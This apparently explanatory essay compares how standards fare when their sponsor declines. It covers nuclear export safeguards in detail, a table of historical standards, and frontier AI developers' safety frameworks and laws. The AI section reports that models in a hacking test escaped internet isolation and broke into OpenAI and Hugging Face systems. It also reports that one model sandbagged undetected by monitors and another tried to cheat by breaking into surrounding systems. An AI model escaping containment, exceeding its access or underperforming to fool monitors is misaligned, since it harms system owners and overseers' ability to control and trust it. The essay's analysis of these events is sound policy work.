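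The United States could usually impose strict conditions on its nuclear exports in the 1960s and 1970s. *A Short Half-Life for the "Gold Standard"* (Lovering, 2026) describes an "elementary bargain" in which buyers accepted American security conditions in return for superior American technology. The United States exported more than 60 commercial reactors to 17 countries, often the buyer's first. It also dominated the sale of reactor fuel, which a customer needs for decades after the reactor is built. In 1978 it warned Argentina that cooperation would end unless Argentina gave up its plans for reprocessing, which Argentina eventually did.

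### From an American law to a common rule

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept full-scope safeguards. Members selling to a country outside the treaty had to require inspection only of the items they sold. India, which had not joined, exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that ran with American heavy water, according to the Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker* (2026).

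Seven suppliers, including the Soviet Union, then began meeting in London and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France had stayed out of the NPT and so out of an earlier committee of exporters, but it joined the new group. In 1977, fifteen states agreed on export guidelines that required inspection of supplied items and restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, but they could not agree to demand full-scope safeguards. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Strulak 1993) is an inside account by the Polish ambassador who chaired the group's 1992 meeting.

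In 1978, Congress went further on its own and made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant American nuclear exports to countries without nuclear weapons. The law also provided for exports to end if the buyer tested a bomb, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2025). The conditions go into *123 agreements*, named after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that requires them. A buyer also needs American consent to enrich or reprocess American material, and the United States can demand its material back if the buyer tests a bomb.

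Other suppliers soon weakened the effect of the American conditions. When the 1978 law stopped American fuel shipments to India's Tarapur power station, France took over the supply. Like the growers who could sell to someone other than the chain, India had an alternative, so the American share of the market limited the penalty.

Strulak dates most of the decisions to demand full-scope safeguards, and two summaries of British government papers, *Pages 43 from FCO 177-96* (2023) and *Page 4 from FCO 177-96* (2023), add those of 1991:

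| Year | Suppliers that adopted the condition |
|---|---|
| 1976 | Canada |
| 1977 | Australia, Sweden |
| 1978 | United States, Poland, Czechoslovakia |
| 1989 | Japan |
| 1990 | Germany |
| 1991 | Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland |
| 1992 | All 27 members of the group |

Canada, whose reactor India had used, acted before the United States. Between 1978 and 1989 no country on the list followed, and the group did not meet for more than thirteen years. Strulak blames the commercial interests of some suppliers and rejects the Cold War as an explanation, because countries on both sides had tried and failed to revive the group.

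Suppliers that had resisted requiring full-scope safeguards changed their minds after the Gulf War of 1991, when they learned that they had sold Iraq much of the equipment for a secret weapons programme. Germany had held out until 1990, but by October 1991 it and Australia were proposing that the Nuclear Suppliers Group add the requirement to its guidelines. The members adopted the condition in Warsaw in April 1992 and amended the guidelines in Lucerne a year later.

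The 1992 policy left two gaps. It allowed for exceptional cases, which suppliers who already had such a policy understood to be threats to the safety of a nuclear plant or to human life, and its new condition applied only to new contracts. According to *Pages 198-201 from FCO 177-1349* (2023), Russia and Germany disagreed about setting an end date for older supply deals, and the group settled for "best endeavours".

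Iraq also exposed a weakness in full-scope safeguards. It belonged to the NPT and had accepted the safeguards, but inspectors mostly went where Iraq had declared nuclear material. The IAEA therefore produced the Additional Protocol in 1997 to give inspectors access to undeclared sites.

### The American lead collapses

Lovering dates the collapse of American control of the market to the 1980s and 1990s, when the US nuclear industry stagnated. Strict export conditions probably lost American suppliers some orders, but American utilities had also stopped ordering reactors, which export rules don't explain.

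The decline continued after the group adopted the American condition. According to American government auditors, the country's share of world exports of uranium and plutonium fell from 29 per cent in 1994 to 10 per cent in 2008, and its share of exports of reactors and their parts fell from 11 to 7 per cent. Of the 52 reactors whose construction began worldwide between 2017 and 2024, 25 were of Chinese design and 23 of Russian design. Most of the Chinese ones are in China, so Russia leads in exports. In mid-2025 Russia was building about 20 reactors in seven other countries, while no American company was leading the construction of a reactor abroad.

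The inspection condition therefore spread as the United States became less able to impose it. Strulak writes that common conditions were meant to ensure "that no supplier would have an unfair advantage". If every seller requires inspection, a buyer who refuses it gains nothing by shopping around. The Soviet Union had also helped to found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and it wanted new nuclear powers no more than the United States did. Russia had therefore already accepted the market's main rule when it succeeded the United States there.

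### India and Pakistan

The United States itself asked for the largest exception. By 2005 it wanted India as a strategic partner, but India had nuclear weapons and would not open its military facilities to inspectors. Congress passed a law in 2006 that let the president waive several legal requirements for India. The suppliers' group, which decides by consensus, also had to agree, so any member could have blocked the deal. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for tougher terms but agreed in September 2008 after heavy American lobbying.

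The waiver let members sell to India even though inspectors would see only the facilities India classed as civilian. The agreement the United States signed with India a month later also gave advance consent to reprocessing, provided India built a new plant for it under IAEA safeguards.

Other suppliers could use the waiver too. Russia has since started building four reactors in India, while American companies had started none by 2025, partly because Indian law exposed equipment makers to claims after an accident. The United States had used much of its influence in the group to obtain an exception that mainly helped its chief competitor sell reactors.

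Russia had tested the rule earlier, in 2001, when it sent fuel to Tarapur under the safety exception. It did so even though nearly all the other members objected that the exception did not apply.

China used the exemption for older contracts. It had begun supplying reactors to Pakistan in the 1990s, before it joined the group in 2004. Pakistan has nuclear weapons and has never joined the NPT. When China agreed to build two more reactors at Chashma, it said its earlier agreement with Pakistan covered them. The United States disagreed, but the group has no court or penalties, and its members had made an exception for India only two years before the dispute became public. China has since completed those two reactors and two larger ones near Karachi, and it began building another at Chashma at the end of 2024. IAEA inspectors check the Chinese reactors but not Pakistan's military plants, which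 was roughly the position before 1992.

### The "gold standard"

In 2009 the United States tried to raise the standard. The United Arab Emirates wanted to buy four South Korean reactors whose design used American technology, so South Korea needed American permission to export them and the Emirates needed a 123 agreement. Lovering points out that without the American technology, the Emirates could have bought the reactors without American conditions. A former leader can thus keep some control through an old design, even when another country makes the sale.

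The Emirates promised not to enrich or reprocess on their own territory. They also agreed to bring the Additional Protocol into force before the United States licensed any exports. If they broke the promise on enrichment, the United States could end cooperation and demand its equipment and material back. In 2010 a State Department spokesman called this "the gold standard".

A standard agreement is much looser. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance*, it restricts what a buyer does with American material but does not stop the buyer from getting enrichment technology elsewhere and using it on other uranium.

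The Obama administration hoped that the Emirati agreement would be a model for the region. But in December 2013 it announced that it would decide case by case whether to require partners to give up enrichment and reprocessing. In its 2014 agreement, Vietnam stated only in the preamble that it intended to buy its fuel on the international market. *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (Menton, 2026) counts 26 agreements in force, of which only those with the Emirates and Taiwan meet the gold standard.

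The new terms spread little. According to the Congressional Research Service's list, the United States signed eleven more agreements after the Emirati one by the middle of 2025, and only Taiwan's had both conditions. The other ten included agreements with Britain and China, where a ban on enrichment would have made little sense because both countries already had nuclear weapons. The remaining eight included agreements with South Korea, Vietnam, the Philippines and Thailand. Taiwan and the Emirates had unusual reasons to accept the conditions, since Taiwan relies on American protection and the Emirates had already settled on a reactor that needed American permission.

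The United States had more success with a narrower rule. In 2011 it led the suppliers' group to allow sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology only to countries that had adopted the Additional Protocol or a similar regional arrangement. Buyers did not have to renounce anything, and the rule applied to every seller in the group. The Additional Protocol has also become common, with 144 signatories according to CFR's *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent*.

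### The agreement with Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia refused the gold standard through more than a decade of negotiations, and in July 2026 the Trump administration signed an agreement without it. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), the text sent to Congress on 24 August does not require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol. Saudi Arabia accepts extra inspections under a separate agreement with the United States, but apparently only at sites where the two countries work together. It could also gain a route to enriching uranium to as much as 20 per cent.

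The United States and Saudi Arabia would first spend two years studying whether enrichment in the kingdom makes commercial sense, and Menton notes that nothing in the agreement obliges the United States to supply the technology. President Trump has said that there will be no enrichment. Two letters on how to carry out the agreement remain secret, so outsiders cannot tell how firm any of this is. Saudi enrichment raises more concern than usual because the crown prince has said that his country would acquire nuclear weapons if Iran did.

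Supporters of the agreement point to competition from other suppliers. The administration hinted that Saudi Arabia might get sensitive technology from suppliers such as China if the United States refused, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that opposes the agreement. *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (Nephew, 2026) took a more favourable view once the text was public. Russia and China offer reactors without requiring the gold standard, so an American refusal might only have moved the sale elsewhere, with fewer American conditions on it.

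This argument is stronger for reactors than for enrichment, because under the 2011 rule no member of the group, including Russia and China, should sell enrichment technology to a country without the Additional Protocol. The commercial gain is also uncertain. The Arms Control Association, which urged the Senate to reject the agreement in a November 2026 brief, expects American reactors to cost more and take longer to build than Russian or South Korean ones. It also cites press reports that one of the secret letters lets Saudi Arabia use foreign companies that offer better terms. If so, the United States could give up its condition and still lose the order, much as it did in India.

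Two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey, introduced a resolution to block the agreement. In early December, Zengerle's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) reported that it was unlikely to pass both houses, and the president could veto it if it did. WGAU's *Senate vote will test support for Trump’s nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) gives 14 December as the date the agreement should take effect, once the governments have exchanged formal notes. The administration also insists that Saudi Arabia must first establish relations with Israel, although the agreement contains no such condition. Democrats won both houses in November, and the new Congress should be able to make implementation difficult, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

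### Whether the rule held

The case that the standard held rests on full-scope safeguards. More than thirty years after the Warsaw meeting, the condition is still in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, and the group has grown from 27 members to 48. Russia, which gained most from the American decline, normally applies the condition. The Saudi agreement does not breach it, because Saudi Arabia has joined the NPT and already accepts full-scope safeguards.

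Requiring full-scope safeguards now loses sellers much less business than it did in 1978. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Spain were then outside the NPT and could have bought from a less demanding seller. All four have since joined, so they must accept full-scope IAEA safeguards whoever sells to them. India and Pakistan are the only countries still outside the treaty that buy power reactors. Suppliers have made exceptions for both, so the requirement has survived mainly where it doesn't lose them sales.

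The condition may still have been useful. Argentina and Brazil might have joined later, or not at all, if they could have kept buying from suppliers who asked for less. The condition may have worked partly by reducing what they gave up by joining. Its effect is hard to judge because both countries also replaced military governments with civilian ones and settled their rivalry.

The conditions on enrichment are under more strain, because many possible buyers have not decided whether they want to enrich uranium. According to Lovering, the Emirates accepted the gold standard on the understanding that the United States would give no other country in the Middle East easier terms, so they could now ask to be released from it. WGAU reports that the administration may use the Saudi agreement as a model elsewhere. The Arms Control Association warns that if the United States makes an exception to the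 2011 rule, other suppliers may make exceptions for states hostile to the United States.

The United States has not yet broken the 2011 rule, because it has transferred no enrichment technology. If the joint study begins when the agreement takes effect and runs for its full two years, it will end in December 2028, a few weeks after the next presidential election. Trump's successor will then probably have to decide whether to build the plant.

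## What the historical cases have in common and where they differ

The American inspection rule spread while American reactor exports were collapsing, but sterling lost its lead soon after Britain did. The table compares these two cases with the others. In the table, "owner" means whoever could change the standard when its sponsor declined. The dates of decline are rough, because a country can lose its lead in trade, shipping and finance at different times.

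| Standard | Kind of rule | Sponsor | Decline | Owner at that date | Enforcer | What the successor wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metre | Coordination | France | 1815–1871 | French state | Each government | Germany: the metre, but not a French-controlled bar | Persisted |
| Foot in the Commonwealth | Coordination | Britain | 1914–1945 | British government | Each government | US: its own foot | Displaced |
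| Greenwich meridian | Coordination | Britain | 1914–1945 | Nobody, then a bureau in Paris | Nobody | US: the same line | Persisted |
| Written Latin | Coordination | Roman Empire | 476 | Catholic Church | Church, universities | Church: Latin for worship | Displaced after more than 1,000 years |
| Persian in Indian courts | Coordination | Mughal Empire | By 1765 | Nobody | Courts | East India Company: Persian at first, then cheaper courts | Displaced after about 70 years |
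| French in diplomacy | Coordination | France | 1871 | Nobody | Nobody | US and Britain: English | Partly displaced from 1919 |
| English as a common language | Coordination | Britain | 1914–1945 | Nobody | Nobody | US: English | Persisted |
| Collision rules | Mostly coordination | Britain | 1914–1945 | Conferences of governments | Flag states, courts | US: the same rules | Persisted |
| Load line | Costly | Britain | 1914–1945 | Britain, then treaty members from 1930 | Port and flag states | US: no limit, then a similar one from 1929 | Persisted |
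| Cable protection | Costly | France, for mostly British cables | 1920s | Treaty members | Flag states | No known objection | Persisted, weakly enforced |
| Marconi's ban on rival sets | Costly | Marconi Company | None before its defeat | The company | The company | Governments: open exchange | Displaced |
| Morse code and SOS | Coordination | Germany | 1918 | Treaty members | Governments | Britain: the same signals | Displaced at sea in 1999 |
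| Sterling | Coordination | Britain | 1914–1931 | Britain | Nobody | US: the dollar | Displaced |
| LIBOR | Coordination for users, costly for banks | London banks | Britain's came before LIBOR | British trade body | Regulator from 2013 | US: its own rate | Displaced |
| English law in shipping | Coordination | Britain | 1914–1945 | English courts | Courts in many countries | US: its own law, but little stake in shipping | Persisted |
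| GOST | Mixed | Soviet Union | 1991 | Soviet state, then a council in Minsk | Each government | EU: its own standards | Kept by Russia's partners, displaced elsewhere |
| Russian railway gauge | Coordination | Russia, then the Soviet Union | 1991 | Each railway | Nobody | EU: its own gauge on new lines | Persisted |
| Full-scope safeguards | Costly | US | 1980s–2000s | US and some other suppliers, then all from 1992 | Supplier governments | Russia: much the same rule | Persisted, with exceptions |
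| "Gold standard" on enrichment | Costly | US | Before the rule | US | US | Russia and China: no such rule | Hardly spread |

### What kept standards in use

All twelve coordination standards had network effects, yet users dropped the foot, Persian and sterling, and French lost its monopoly in diplomacy. The vegetable growers were stuck with their old crates because nobody wanted to change first, but these users could get around that problem. Commonwealth governments set dates for going metric, and the government of India could change the language of its own courts. Treasuries could leave sterling one bond at a time. Shipowners can leave English law just as easily, but mostly have not. Network effects are therefore better at explaining why change is slow than whether it happens.

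Physical equipment also slows change. Ukraine dropped most of its Soviet product standards but has barely begun to change its railway gauge. Both were inherited from Russian rule, and Ukraine had the same political reason to drop them, so the cost of replacing track, wagons and locomotives probably explains most of the difference. But some standards last without equipment. English law needs none, and the Greenwich meridian is still used although the engraved chart plates that its supporters cited in 1884 are not. Equipment doesn't always prevent change either, since British factories had plenty of inch-based tools and still went metric when their customers did.

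Common bodies have a better record, though how much they contributed is hard to tell. English law, the English language and the Russian gauge all persisted without one. The GOST council in Minsk was a common body, but Ukraine left because Russia dominated it.

Some wider evidence suggests that technical bodies tend to survive. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2021), in *What kills international organisations?*, traced 561 intergovernmental organisations created since 1815. Between 1939 and 1949, 4 of the 25 technical ones ended, compared with 15 of the 39 others. The gap was wider around the First World War, when 11 per cent of technical bodies and 46 per cent of the others ended. Technical bodies did no better than the rest in the Depression, perhaps because they ran out of money. The figures for that decade may be unreliable, because the overall death rate is given as 22 per cent, which is lower than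 the rate for either group.

Younger organisations were also more likely to end. In 1939–49, 55 per cent of those less than ten years old did, about twice the average. Fourteen bodies founded before 1914 survived both world wars and still operate, including the International Bureau of Weights and Measures and the International Telecommunication Union. A shared body set up just before a crisis may therefore give a standard little protection.

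Luck can also affect whether a standards body survives. Büthe and Alshadafan explain in *The International Electrotechnical Commission* that the IEC's rules let its secretary general stay in office until the next meeting, whenever that was. A federation of national standards bodies, by contrast, had to meet at least every three years. It last met in 1939 and could not meet in 1942 because of the war, so it arguably ceased to exist.

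The IEC has since tried to keep China, a rising power, inside the organisation. It gave China an automatic seat on its governing boards in 2011, and a Chinese president took office in 2020. China provided the secretariat for five technical committees in 2000 and twelve in 2022. It has also promoted its own national standards through the Belt and Road Initiative, its foreign infrastructure programme, so its larger role in the IEC has not ended the competition over standards.

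A sponsor may also leave the common body it helped to create. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) studied 532 organisations from 1909 onwards and found that withdrawals in general did not raise the risk that an organisation would end, but a founding member's withdrawal did. When an economically powerful member left, the organisation was more likely to survive, often because the member returned or the others agreed to reforms. A declining sponsor is usually a founder and no longer as powerful, so its departure threatens the organisation more than the general finding suggests. Britain and France avoided this problem by remaining members.

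The successor's wishes fit more of the cases in the table than any other cause. Germany wanted the metre, the United States already used Greenwich and the British collision rules, and Russia already accepted the main rule for nuclear sellers, and those standards survived. Sterling lost out when the United States had its own alternative. But the Commonwealth dropped the foot even though the United States used it, and the EU has so far replaced little of the Russian gauge despite offering to pay. The Bank for International Settlements survived even though the United States demanded its liquidation in 1944. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni credits European central bankers, who lobbied to keep it.

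The test is also biased towards this explanation, because for several standards the main evidence that the successor was content with the standard is that it left the standard unchanged.

National laws are easier to reverse than they seem. The foot was in the laws of Britain's former colonies, and GOST standards had legal force in all fifteen Soviet republics, but governments repealed many of these laws once they had a reason to. The metre's place in the laws of 189 countries makes a worldwide change hard to imagine, but may not prevent one. Standards can also spread with little legislation, as the Greenwich meridian did. Laws help more when a standard is burdensome to follow, because each country that adopts it can penalize violations without relying on the power that set it.

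### What displaced them

New technology ended the use of SOS at sea. But satellites did not displace the Greenwich meridian, and radar did not displace the collision rules, because navigators with better instruments still needed a common zero line and an agreed way to pass one another.

Scandal explains the end of at most one standard, LIBOR, and Euribor survived a similar scandal. Scandals and disasters also helped two burdensome rules spread, the load line after the Vestris sank and full-scope safeguards after the discovery of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme.

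Political rejection led countries to drop standards that were cheap to replace, such as product documents and the language of Rwanda's schools. It did not lead any former colony to drop the metre, nor did it lead most former Soviet states to rebuild their railways to a different gauge.

The dollar's deeper markets helped it displace sterling, but this is the only clear case of deeper markets helping to displace an established standard. New York's large financial markets, for example, did not draw shipping contracts away from English law.

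### How few costly rules there are

Only five of the nineteen standards are plainly costly rules, and two of those cannot show what happens after a sponsor declines. The Marconi Company was still the market leader when governments defeated its rule, and the United States had already lost its lead in nuclear exports when it proposed the gold standard in 2009. That leaves cable protection, the load line and full-scope safeguards. The cable rules are still in force, but few states punish offenders, so only the load line and full-scope safeguards support the claim that a costly rule can outlast its sponsor's lead.

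In both cases, other large states had their own reasons to want the rule and took over some of the enforcement. Neither rule survived unchanged, though, and in each case the sponsor helped to loosen it.

Of the twelve coordination standards, six are still in general use and two lasted a long time before another standard or a new technology replaced them. All three costly rules still exist in some form. The raw count contradicts the growers' example, which implies that costly rules fail first. But three cases are too few to compare rates, and costly rules that quietly lapsed are especially easy to miss.

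### Whether these cases are a fair sample

Historians are more likely to write about a standard that survived than one that nobody remembers. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds the same bias in research on international organisations, where scholars have concentrated on NATO's survival and neglected the alliances that dissolved. Of the 561 organisations in the study, 216 had ended. Mariners used at least eleven prime meridians in the early 1880s, and only Greenwich is in general use today, so a study of Greenwich alone would miss that most of them did not last.

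Including failures in the table reduces survivorship bias but does not remove it, because these failures are well known. Omitting forgotten failures inflates the overall survival rate. It distorts the comparison between causes less, unless a cause also affects whether a standard is remembered. A common body probably makes a standard more likely to be remembered, since it keeps minutes and archives. If failed standards without a common body are more likely to be missing, the table understates how much a common body helps.

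Britain sponsored seven of the nineteen standards, including five of the nine that persisted. Its successor was a friendly country that spoke English, had inherited English law and already used many British rules, so British standards may look more durable than they would have been under a hostile successor.

The Rhine and Danube commissions both protected free navigation, and Germany withdrew from both in November 1936. After the Second World War, the western Allies controlled the Rhine, and the Rhine commission still operates. On the Danube, the Soviet Union controlled the votes of all but one of the states along the river. It rejected French, British and American proposals to restore free navigation under a revised commission. A new convention followed in 1948 without the western powers, and the commitment to free navigation soon faded.

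Free navigation requires a state on a riverbank to give up favouring its own ships. Coordination standards have survived better than rules like this under hostile successors. Germany kept the metre after defeating France, and Britain used a German distress signal through two wars with Germany. The objection that a standard lasted because the successor was friendly is therefore strongest against the load line. Nuclear safeguards partly answer it, because Russia was America's rival and still wanted the rule.

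Another weakness is that decline is hard to date. Nobody in 1884 knew when British sea power would fade, and Keohane may have thought American dominance was over decades too early. The choice of date matters little for most standards, which persisted or failed whichever reasonable date one picks, but it matters a lot for the claim that a sponsor should hand its standard to a common body before the sponsor declines. Britain handed over the load line in 1930, after its share of shipping had begun to fall but before its fleet dropped in rank.

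### Standards that keep only their name

A standard can also keep its name while its content changes. Büthe and Alshadafan ask how much an organisation can adapt before it no longer counts as having survived. They first list its essential features, then check whether those remain. Applied to standards, this test separates the metre from GOST. The metre's definition has changed several times while the length stayed practically the same, but a recent GOST may be a translated ISO standard. For the load line, the answer depends on whether the essential feature is a legal limit or the depth that Parliament fixed in 1890.

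*Governance abhors a Vacuum* (Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2024) examined 26 major international organisations that had ended and found that legal arrangements or assets carried over in 21 cases. The rules of the 1884 cable convention likewise reached most countries through a later treaty.

The best check on all this would be a study that followed every standard issued in some period to its end. *Essential Patents and Standard Dynamics*, by Baron, Blind and Pohlmann, comes closest. It covers 3,551 international computing and telecommunications standards issued between 1988 and 2008. By 2010, standards bodies had withdrawn 367 of them, about one in ten, with no direct successor. They had also withdrawn 1,709 individual versions, mostly because newer versions replaced them, so a standard often kept its name while its text changed.

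The study also found that an owner with money at stake can prolong a standard's life. It compared standards that included patented technology with similar ones that did not. If patents made no difference, about 42 of the patented standards would have been replaced, but only 21 were. There were also 350 new versions, compared with an expected 192. Patent holders earn licence fees while a standard is in use, so they have a reason to improve it and to resist a replacement.

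These results cover at most 22 years in a fast-changing industry, and the decline of a leading power usually takes longer. *Factors Influencing the Lifetime of Telecommunication and Information Technology Standards* links faster technological change with shorter lifetimes, so standards for bolts or ships' lights may last much longer. Neither study measures whether the country behind a standard was losing its lead. StanDat, a database of ISO standards from 1947 to 2023, records which committee developed each standard and the stages of its life. Researchers could combine it with trade figures to test whether standards have shorter lives when the countries that led their committees decline.

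## The safety norms of today's frontier AI developers

The oldest safety policies for advanced AI date from 2023, so it is too early to tell how long they will last. They resemble the load line and the nuclear export conditions more than the metre, because most of them are costly to obey. Most come from *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. These include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in China, and Mistral in France.

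### How the norms work

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy that names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards required when a model reaches them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three capabilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. It covers harms that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Each capability has two thresholds. At "High", a model would significantly worsen an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. At "Critical", a model could create an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while still developing it.

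Developers test each model to see which threshold it has reached. They might ask it to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. A poor result proves little unless the testers tried hard, because the model may have lacked the right tools or underperformed on purpose. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists the intention to avoid such underestimates among the features that company policies share.

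Testing can also be dangerous. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI models got around the controls that cut them off from the internet. They broke into part of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities.

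Outside evaluators check a company's own results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS. The agreements are voluntary, so the companies can largely decide what access to give.

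When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a report, often called a *system card*, on the model's test results and safeguards. These reports can include unfavorable findings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra disclosed that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing.

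A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear and aviation companies already write them. For a model in training, the main claim might be that it cannot do harm outside the company. The developer would have to show that each barrier around the model holds, that monitors would notice a breach, and that staff could stop the model in time. Reviewers can look for the weakest step in the argument, which is harder to do with a list of test scores.

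The last norm is keeping the power to halt training. It requires a working switch and someone with the authority and will to use it when a competitor may be catching up.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

Under its safety framework, OpenAI rates a model Critical for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It gives the same rating to a model that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

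| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI releases the first model it treats as High for hacking |
| 7 August | It announces that it cannot rule out Critical for Astra, and pauses work on the model that does not meet stricter controls |
| 18 August | It reports a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts a large training run |
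| 1 September | It concludes that Astra is Critical and that the safeguards are sufficient |
| 3 September | It releases Astra |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the rating. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of building attacks from known security flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Separately, experts had it attack a hardened browser, and it produced a web page that could run commands on the computer of anyone who opened it.

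OpenAI's safeguards were meant to stop criminals from using Astra and to stop Astra from acting without permission. In tests where people tried to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters were in place for requests the model did not refuse. OpenAI also gave both models a chance to cheat on a very hard task by breaking into the systems around it. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none.

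The safeguards required a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that checking what a model is doing takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running it.

The framework clearly influenced what OpenAI did, but it is hard to say how much. Some of the delay had another cause, since the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra took no part. When OpenAI first suspected that Astra was Critical, it paused only the activities that fell short of its new controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This may satisfy the framework, which requires a halt only until the company has specified its safeguards. But OpenAI wrote the rule, rated the model and judged the safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, executives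 can accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

### From company policies to Seoul and Beijing

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed on 18 December, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced a shared version, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed at first, and 20 have now signed. They promised to test for severe risks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be unacceptable, and withhold a model that crossed them.

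Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Zhipu and DeepSeek, signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the two texts and finds similar and sometimes identical wording. Both groups promise to have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to be open about what the models can do, and to give staff responsibility for safety. Singer concludes that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one directly.

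But the Chinese text adopts only the less demanding parts of the Seoul commitments. It omits the thresholds, and with them the promise that could stop a release. Singer suggests that the Chinese government did not want to seem restrictive while it was encouraging companies to use AI. The text gives more attention to protecting data and critical infrastructure, and it has a clause on safety measures for open-source projects. Several Chinese companies release *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

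The Chinese commitments also had different sponsors. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry organised them, and a ministry think tank announced them. The alliance's earlier pledges led to Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so the commitments may carry more weight in China than a voluntary promise would elsewhere.

### The European code and the American state laws

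The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act gives few details, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show how they will comply. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that don't sign still have to obey the Act.

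California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. According to TensorFeed, it took effect on 1 January 2026. CSIS gives the date as January 2027, but that is when New York's RAISE Act takes effect.

| Text | Who owns it | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Signatory companies and two governments | Nobody | Bad publicity |
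| Chinese commitments, 2024 | State-guided industry alliance | Nobody directly | Possible official displeasure |
| EU AI Act and code | EU lawmakers; the Commission approves the code | European Commission | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | State legislature | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | State legislature | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

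The American fines are small. The main duties in California and New York apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of revenue. The European maximum is at least fifteen times that share. The rule in the growers' example held only while the penalty exceeded the cost of obeying. Postponing a major model could cost a developer far more than $1 million, although a lawsuit also brings bad publicity and forces a company to hand over documents.

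The laws also differ in which models they cover. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, while the EU presumes that a model poses serious risks at 10²⁵, a tenth as many. The European Commission can also add models below its threshold, whereas the American laws exempt developers with little revenue from most duties, however capable their models are.

CSIS finds four duties in all the texts it compared. A developer must have a safety framework, publish it at least in part, assess risks and reduce them. The duties that would have cost the most mostly dropped out as bills moved towards becoming law:

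| Duty | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Be able to shut a model down completely | In a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024; absent from the later state bills |
| Withhold a model that poses too high a risk | In an early version of the New York bill, then removed |
| Submit to outside evaluation | Removed in California and New York; kept in Illinois's recently approved law |

The European code requires outside evaluation, but a company can skip it if its model is similar to one already judged safe or if the company cannot find qualified evaluators.

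CSIS doubts that the EU exported its rules to the American states. The compute threshold in the state laws comes from a 2023 American presidential order. Many of the same people worked on the texts in both places, and many of the same companies lobbied over them. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported the vetoed California bill and then chaired a working group on the European code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair of another group and co-wrote the report that guided SB 53. The norms are therefore harder to attribute to one leading power than the load line was. American developers wrote the first policies, and governments then required the parts that the developers were mostly following already.

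### Standards bodies

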